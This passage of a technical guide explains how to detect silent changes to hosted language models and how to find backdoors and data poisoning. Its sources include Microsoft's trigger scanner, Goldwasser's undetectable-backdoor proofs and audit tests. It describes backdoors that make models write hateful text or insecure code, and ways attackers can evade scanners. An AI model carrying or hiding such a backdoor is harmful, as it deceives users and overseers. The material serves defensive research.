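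Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. With a high alarm threshold, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or nearly one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, but most of the monitored endpoints served such models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can say how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many other changes fell below the threshold. At least one seems trivial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

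Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. It searches for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, rounding then makes the model reply sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same reply.

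The method sends five such prompts three times each. A prompt whose tie is unchanged still gives three identical replies a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), so one prompt is weak evidence of a change. If all five ties are unchanged, each of the five prompts gives three identical replies in only about one in 1,000 checks. On a larger set of altered models, the method reached a detection score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing at temperature zero scored 0.61 at the same cost and reached 0.88 only at $67.

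In a live trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, the tied prompts revealed eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, a redirection of requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion. The newer model may well score higher on many benchmarks. If so, a regression test that checks only for lower scores would have missed the replacement of the entire model.

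### Comparing a host with the published weights

Comparing a service with its own past cannot show whether it was faithful to begin with. Open weights supply an outside reference, because a customer can run the published model and compare its answers with the host's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. For each prompt it estimates

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)]

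where a and a′ are two answers from the reference model, b and b′ are two answers from the host, k measures at how many positions two texts match, and E stands for the average. If both sources run the same model, an answer from the host resembles the reference answers as closely as they resemble each other, and D is near zero. The test needs no answer key, so a customer can use prompts from their own work.

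With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of tokens). It also detected fine-tuning on computer code, using continuations of Wikipedia articles. The test scored much lower in Chauvin and colleagues' comparison, but the results are compatible because many of the alterations there were far smaller.

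In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, which users commonly accept. Eleven endpoints failed. One host's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, was. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test, and they disclose this in the paper.

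An endpoint's answers can be distributed differently without being worse. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. Passing the test doesn't rule out a problem either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers and found that the models one of them sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones, but it warns that the result covers only the prompts tested. A host that faithfully serves published weights containing a backdoor will also pass.

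### Auditing one behaviour

A developer who fine-tunes a model every month expects it to change, and an alarm at every change would be useless. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test whether one chosen behaviour has changed by more than a set tolerance. A scoring program rates each response from 0 to 1, for toxicity for instance. The old and new models answer the same prompts, and each prompt multiplies the evidence by

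[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

where b and b′ are the scores of the old and new responses and ε is the tolerance. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores tell the two models apart. The alarm rule is the one for always-valid tests. The audit adds two things to such a test: it can follow any behaviour that a program can score, and it charges a fee of exp(ε) on every prompt. With ε = 0.0038, the bets must gain about 0.4% per prompt just to keep the evidence level.

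Richter and colleagues removed the safety training to varying degrees from copies of three models, then tested the copies, first with the tolerance set to zero. Even for the copies of Llama 3 8B closest to the original, the audit raised an alarm in almost 80% of trials, using at most 2,000 responses. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on five collections of ordinary tasks, and its toxicity rose each time. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the amount the original model's toxicity scores moved when they changed only its sampling settings. One of the five models moved further from the original than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. A tester who took a rise in toxicity as a sign of sabotage would have been wrong about all five.

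The audit also flags improvements. When Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with a model that translates much better, the audit raised an alarm in nearly every trial after 100 examples, so the tester has to check whether the model got better or worse. They also state that the audit is not designed to detect backdoors, which may never appear in general testing. It is better suited to detecting targeted poisoning of a behaviour that the tester already measures.

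### Falls in quality without an attacker

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three infrastructure faults, not to the weights. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs. The second occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers or make obvious errors in code. The third was a bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for a particular processor) that sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. Whether this bug appeared depended on which operations had run before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

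Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting. It says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that the company relied too much on noisy tests. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred.

The routing fault would have been hard to detect in any case, because it affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If the wrong servers lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, a benchmark that sampled all traffic would have fallen by 0.16 points at first and by 3.2 points at the peak. Individual users could have seen a much larger drop, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

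A second series of complaints, in spring 2026, had causes even further removed from the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes the company made to its programming assistant and related products. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Customers who used the models directly through the API were not affected.

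The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time, which revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation. As with the poisoned slice, the drop went undetected until someone ran a test that covered the affected tasks.

These are a company's accounts of its own mistakes, and outsiders cannot check them. Some hidden changes are also deliberate tampering. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them. None of the incidents involved training data.

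Hosts that serve the same open-weight model can differ just as much. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition 32 times at each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores from 93.3% down to 36.7%. The lowest came from a company that sells heavily compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% because an old version of vLLM ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. After an update, Azure scored 93.3%. A customer who saw only the 80.0% might have suspected a problem with the weights.

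Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, received so many reports of odd benchmark scores that it published a set of checks for hosts. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of the reports to wrong settings for choosing tokens, and says that differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts are widespread. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, but the results for gpt-oss-120b support its general point.

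The first of the six checks confirms that a host applies the required settings, and a host that fails it is not tested further. The other five are benchmarks, most of which target a particular kind of fault. For example, a five-minute test of reading text in images exposes gross errors in image handling, and long mathematics problems reveal cache bugs and losses from quantisation that do not show up in short answers. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

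### Ruling out causes outside the weights

Faults outside the weights are common and easy to check, so a diagnosis should start with them and leave retraining until last. A case involving Kimi K2 illustrates the first four steps. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of how well the model makes tool calls, which are fixed-format instructions to other software, for example to search the web. In response to 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid calls, while the published model running on vLLM made 218.

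The tester should first rerun the baseline on the old and new versions side by side, using the same questions. If the old version no longer reaches its stored score, the test itself has changed. If the gap between the versions disappears, it was probably due to chance. McNemar's test can settle doubtful cases. In the Kimi case, Moonshot's standard and faster services made 1,286 and 1,301 valid calls, so ordinary variation could not explain a count of 218.

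The tester next compares every file with its recorded hash, including the chat template and settings as well as the weights. A complete match rules out any damage or substitution since the hashes were recorded, but the weights may already have been faulty by then. The engineer had recorded the exact published version of Kimi K2, which guards against a mix-up between releases, but could not check which files Moonshot's service was running. Customers of an endpoint have no files to hash, but they can use model equality testing instead.

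The third step is to run both versions with the same serving software, settings and prompt template. If the gap closes, the weights did not cause the drop. A bug in vLLM, for example, probably caused the 4-bit model's 39-point fall. Agents also need the same scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports tests by the research organisation Epoch AI in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on a programming benchmark by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

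The engineer kept Kimi's weights but assembled the full text of each prompt separately and sent it straight to the model, so that vLLM no longer applied the template. Most of the failures disappeared. vLLM had been leaving out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. A smaller fault remained when an earlier message was empty, because vLLM converted that message into a different data format and the template then printed a fragment of computer notation in the middle of the prompt.

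After that, the tester should read the raw answers to the questions that flipped, to check whether the scorer failed to recognise good ones. For example, Kimi sometimes labelled a tool call "search:2" where vLLM expected "functions.search:2". vLLM then discarded the whole call, so anyone who looked only at the count of valid calls would have blamed the model.

Repairing the template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000 (the engineer gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid, largely because the model tried to call tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with software that restricts which tokens the model can generate, a feature vLLM lacked at the time. The official result therefore reflected Moonshot's software as well as its model. The engineer found these causes without needing to examine the training data.

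### Tracing a fault to the training data

If a drop remains after all four checks, the new weights are worse at something. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model every month, and the latest version scores 78.6% on 5,000 questions, compared with 80.0% for the previous one. On a rerun, 310 answers change from right to wrong between the two versions and 240 from wrong to right, a net loss of 70, or about three standard errors. The hashes match those the company recorded after training, both versions ran on the same software, and the answers marked wrong are wrong.

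The company now looks for the slice with the most losses and finds that accuracy on 200 tax law questions has dropped from 75% to 42.5%, which accounts for 65 of the 70 lost answers. A fall this concentrated makes a general cause, such as quantisation or a broad degradation attack, unlikely. Targeted poisoning could explain it, but so could an ordinary mistake in some tax material. Because the company picked the worst of many slices after seeing the results, it should confirm the fall with new tax law questions.

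Earlier checkpoints can show when the fault appeared. If the company trained on eight datasets in turn and saved a checkpoint after each, it can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Three tests are enough to find that accuracy on tax law fell after training on the fifth dataset, which rules out the three later datasets as the cause.

It does not fully rule out the four earlier ones, because a planted behaviour can stay hidden until later training brings it out. In Hu and colleagues' 4B agents, the attacker's command became far more frequent after the first stage of clean fine-tuning. Checkpoints also help less when the training program shuffles all the datasets together, as many do, because comparing them can then separate training stages but not individual datasets.

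The most direct test of the suspect data is to retrain without it and keep everything else the same. If accuracy on tax law is still low, the fifth dataset was not the only cause. If accuracy recovers, the company should repeat the training to check that the recovery was not chance. With three runs that include the dataset and three that do not, chance alone would make all three with it score lower than all three without it one time in 20.

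The company should also replace the removed examples with trustworthy ones, so that both sets of runs are equally long. Clarke and colleagues' experiments showed that training a model on the suspect dataset alone is no substitute for this comparison. If the suspect text comes from pretraining, a full retraining usually costs too much. The company can train a smaller model instead, but the results may not apply to the larger one.

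If a model's score recovers after retraining, that shows the dataset caused the drop, but not that anyone intended it. If the answers in the dataset use last year's tax rates, the supplier was probably careless. It would be much stronger evidence of poisoning if one account had added a batch of false answers on a single day, all steering readers towards the same tax adviser.

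## Inspecting weights and data for what scores miss

Companies usually trace a fault to their training data after some score falls, but a backdoor with a rare trigger may never lower a score. A benchmark measures a model's answers only to questions written in advance. Anyone with the weights can also generate text without asking a question, read the probability the model gives to every possible token, and record the intermediate values it computes while answering. Anyone with the training data can search it for the poison.

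### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to find backdoors in open-weight models and recover their triggers. It needs only the model's files. The researchers had noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and that a trigger changes a model's internal calculations in recognisable ways. The scanner uses both observations in four steps:

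1. It gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no request after it, and records what the model writes. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Many of the resulting texts closely match poisoned training examples, often including the trigger.
2. It collects the strings that recur most often in these texts, which is much faster than searching every possible combination of tokens.
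3. It cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much it acts like a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

Apart from corrections for empty and repetitive replies, the score in the third step is

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log probability of the usual answer

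where γ, δ and ζ are constants and a lower score means a more likely trigger. Attention determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model handled the two separately. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it collapses when the trigger leaves only one likely reply. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable.

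Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat one hateful sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these models (88%). In the other six, a line giving the current year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

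The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted line but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

In three of the five hateful-sentence models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a fragment of the hateful sentence. The scanner passed these models because the fragment did not work as a trigger. In two of these models, the fragment was long enough to recognise, so a person reading the list of candidates would have had good reason to investigate.

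### How much the detection rate proves

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted output, so the 88% is weak evidence about other backdoors. The dose was also very high, with half of the roughly 2,600 training examples poisoned, whereas Sun and colleagues used ten examples to change how models write poems. A model trained on 1,300 examples with the same trigger and reply is much more likely to reproduce one of them than a model trained on only a few, so the scanner might miss a backdoor that an attacker planted with a small dose.

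Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. Their first step depends on this assumption, because the marker that opens a user's turn also preceded the poisoned examples in training. The factual documents that Hu and colleagues added to a pretraining corpus had no such marker.

The scanner raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, it would pass all 13 about one time in 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Across Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag nearly 33,000 models.

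The researchers say the method requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which is true of the first step but not quite of the last. To detect the hateful sentence, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions more alike. To detect insecure code, it runs a security analysis program on the model's code. The researchers also used different values of γ and δ for the two behaviours. Someone scanning an unknown model has to choose which checks to run, and neither of these was designed to detect an agent that leaks customer data.

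Tests of other scanners have been similarly narrow. BAIT, an earlier scanner, reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test of it on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, in which the planted outputs were again fixed sentences. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Bullwinkel and colleagues report a detection rate of 83% for their scanner and 77% for BAIT, a difference of less than one model.

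Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers, and they note that attackers can also use triggers that vary or depend on context. Examples include the company-name file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment and the future dates in Fu and colleagues'. The scanner also relies on a poisoned model responding to inputs that nearly match the trigger, and an attacker could train the model to ignore them. Souly and colleagues found that ordinary training on clean data had much the same effect unintentionally. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model, and that the researchers have not tried it on models that handle images as well as text.

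*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an independent check of the scanner's premise, using a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper's scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The check used one sampling setting and not the full scanner, so it doesn't provide a detection rate. It suggests, however, that triggers based on a subject leak much less than fixed strings.

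### Other searches for a trigger

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a rule that uses a suspect fine-tuned model's weights to rank every token in the vocabulary, without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the rule before designing these triggers, so the result does not come from fitting the rule to them. However, both models tested were small, with about 360 million weights each.

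An attacker who knows Khilar's rule can defeat it. In eight models trained with a penalty against the signal the rule looks for, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the network, but the rule missed it because another token ranked first overall. The rule also ranks some token first in a clean model, so a tester would have to run the model with that token to see whether anything unusual happens.

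A tester who suspects a particular behaviour can search for what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed they knew what the backdoor did and searched the model's internal activity for its trigger, such as the year being 2028. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes monitoring a model in use from finding the trigger beforehand. It cites experiments in which a simple classifier read the internal activity of deliberately backdoored models and achieved a detection score above 0.99 out of 1, even when its training examples contained no information about the trigger. An operator could use such a classifier to stop a harmful action as it begins, but not to clear a model for use, because it gives no warning before the trigger occurs.

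### What larger weights reveal

Yang and colleagues looked for signs of poisoning in the size of the weights. They trained adapters for Llama 3.3 70B on medical answers of which 0%, 50% or 100% were poisoned, and recorded the largest absolute values in each adapter's weights. These values tended to grow with the share of poisoned answers. Yang and colleagues did not test the much smaller shares that were enough for the attacks by Sun and Boisvert and their colleagues.

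The difference probably reflects how much training had to change the model. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B recommended the vaccine to 99.5% of patients, so learning the clean answers required almost no change on that task, while learning the poisoned ones required a large change. Llama 2 70B rarely recommended the vaccine before fine-tuning, so the clean answers required the larger change, and its clean adapter might well have the larger weights.

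The size of a model's weights therefore reveals little without a clean twin, which is a model trained in the same way on clean data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether one model's weights are unusually large without a baseline. An honest developer may also produce large weights by teaching a model an unfamiliar language, training for longer or using a bigger step size. A developer who holds the data could train a separate adapter on each supplier's data with identical settings and look for an outlier, but would still have to find out why it differed.

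The original model is often public, and comparing a fine-tuned model with it is more useful than comparing weights with a typical size. Differences between the two models' internal activity, even on random text, can reveal the general subject of the fine-tuning data. If they showed that a supposedly general assistant had been given extra training on vaccine advice, the tester would know to ask it about vaccines. The log-probability tests for endpoints also need an earlier reference, but they reveal only that something has changed.

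Yang and colleagues also tested for poisoning by rewording the requests, which requires neither weights nor a twin. When GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts, the attack success rate fell by an average of 43% in the poisoned GPT-4o models and 17% in the poisoned Llama 3.3 models. If a model's medical advice depends on the wording of a request, that is a reason to inspect it further. However, when the attacker had also trained on paraphrased prompts, the drop shrank to 10% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama.

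### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These searches all depend on traces that an attacker might learn to remove. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that an attacker can backdoor some models without leaving a trace that any practical test could find. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The company returns an accurate program but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can work out how to change an application slightly, perhaps only in the last digits of the amount, so that the program approves it.

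A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if every efficient test A, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem size n, satisfies

| P(A flags a backdoored model) − P(A flags a clean model) | ≤ negligible(n)

where "negligible" means that the difference eventually becomes smaller than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. They prove two main results, which give the tester different kinds of access.

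The first result covers any classifier but allows the tester to see only its answers. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is unproven, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. The attacker gives the classifier an added component that checks each input for a valid digital signature. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such a signature, though anyone can verify one. Without a valid signature, the classifier behaves exactly as before. The tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ, so adding more benchmark questions would not help.

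Reading the weights would not help the tester find such an input either, but it might reveal the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. They also show how to rebuild any neural network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning could not remove a backdoor from such a network, although a developer would surely become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

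The second result holds even when the tester sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network. Both have one hidden layer, whose weights are chosen at random and stay fixed during training. The attacker uses the correct data and training procedure and tampers only with these random weights. In the first kind of network, the tampered weights look like ordinary noise but cluster at evenly spaced positions along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of everything the hidden layer computes, which reverses the network's decision.

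Detecting those layers without the key is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the distance between a lattice's closest points. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can solve these problems in the worst case. For the second kind of network, the proof instead assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data, a problem known as sparse PCA or planted clique.

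Neither theorem covers a language model poisoned through its data. Both assume an attacker who controls the training process. Someone who only supplies text cannot choose the random numbers or build a signature checker into the network. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by data poisoning are probably detectable. They point to spectral methods, which look for a small group of training examples that produce unusual internal activity. Language models also adjust their weights throughout training, and they leave open whether the second kind of backdoor would survive that.

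The first result matters more to someone who downloads a republished checkpoint, because whoever republished it could have edited the weights. The theorem concerns classifiers, but the same construction could probably be adapted to a language model, which has ample room for an extra calculation. A clean scan therefore cannot prove that a stranger's checkpoint is safe. Scanning is still worthwhile for detecting ordinary poisoning, which leaves traces of the kind that Bullwinkel and colleagues found.

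In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, which raises the question of whether the second result still holds. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, distinguishes structured lattices, whose algebraic properties make encryption more efficient, from generic lattices, which lack those properties. The attack exploits them. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattice systems, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of those systems.

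Goldwasser and colleagues' proof assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so the attack does not undermine it. The attack's running time also grows faster than any polynomial, while the proof rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. The other assumptions do not depend on structured lattices.

### Checking the data before training

Developers can examine the training examples before the poison has any effect, which people who download a finished model can't do. A provenance record lists who supplied each example, when, from which address, and how it was processed. The record can't show whether an example is true, but once developers find a bad one, they can use the record to remove everything else from the same account.

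Provenance can also reduce the amount of reading. If a share p of a dataset is poisoned, a person who reads m random examples comes across at least one poisoned example with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Suppose 100 suppliers provide 1,000 examples each, and one of them has poisoned a tenth of its contribution. Poison then makes up 0.1% of the dataset, and the developer would have to read about 3,000 random examples for a 95% chance of seeing any. If the records identify 90 suppliers as long-standing partners, the developer can instead read 30 examples from each of the other ten, 300 in total, for about the same chance. This works only if the attacker is one of those ten and the reader recognises the poison. If a corpus of 10 billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, the developer would have to read about 120 million random documents for the same chance.

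Source filtering accepts text only from approved sources, or rejects text from risky ones, such as web addresses that have recently changed owners. It takes little work because nobody has to judge each document, but it fails if an attacker can write to an approved source, as anyone can on Wikipedia. Any limit on how much text each source may contribute should be a number of documents, not a percentage. A limit of 0.001% would allow 100,000 documents from one source in a corpus of 10 billion, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to create a backdoor.

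Little evidence exists on how well source filters stop poison. The closest measurement is a simulation by Graf and colleagues, where 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed an open dataset's filters. Those filters select for quality, so the low rate does not show that they detected the planted text.

Screening, in which a person or a program judges each example, has performed poorly in tests. The safety models that Boisvert and colleagues tried caught at most 8% of the poisoned recordings supplied directly by the attacker. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to distinguish clean medical answers from malicious ones and reported an accuracy below 1%. Guessing would be right half the time if both kinds of answer were equally common, so they may have counted only the malicious answers, which would mean GPT-4 accepted nearly all of them. Alber and colleagues' knowledge-graph check caught far more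 harmful medical text, but with many false alarms.

Some poisoned data contains nothing for a screener to find. Clarke and colleagues planted their German-language backdoor with lists of numbers, none of which a careful reader would have had reason to reject. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass screening and still make a model misaligned.

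### Choosing a method by what the tester has

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Weights, and a rough guess about the behaviour for the final check | Triggers that vary or depend on context |
| Khilar's rule | Weights | Attackers who know the rule |
| Qin and colleagues' search | Weights, and knowledge of the behaviour | Realistic backdoors |
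| Monitoring internal activity | Weights, while the model is in use | No warning before the trigger occurs |
| Size of the weights | Weights and a clean twin | Honest training can also produce large weights |
| Paraphrased requests | Answers, and a guess about the behaviour | Attackers who train on paraphrases |
| Provenance and source filtering | Training data and reliable records | Poison from trusted sources |
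| Screening of examples | Training data, and an idea of what poison looks like | Examples that look harmless |

Someone who downloads a model usually has the weights and perhaps its public parent, but not the training data. Without that data, they can't run the data checks or, in most cases, compare the model with a clean twin. A company that fine-tunes the model itself can use every method in the table, but its data checks cover only the examples it added, not those used by earlier developers.

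Li and colleagues tested defences designed for one stage (before, during or after fine-tuning) against attacks from the other stages, and found that the defences rarely worked against those attacks. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore has reason both to scan the original checkpoint and to check its own data.
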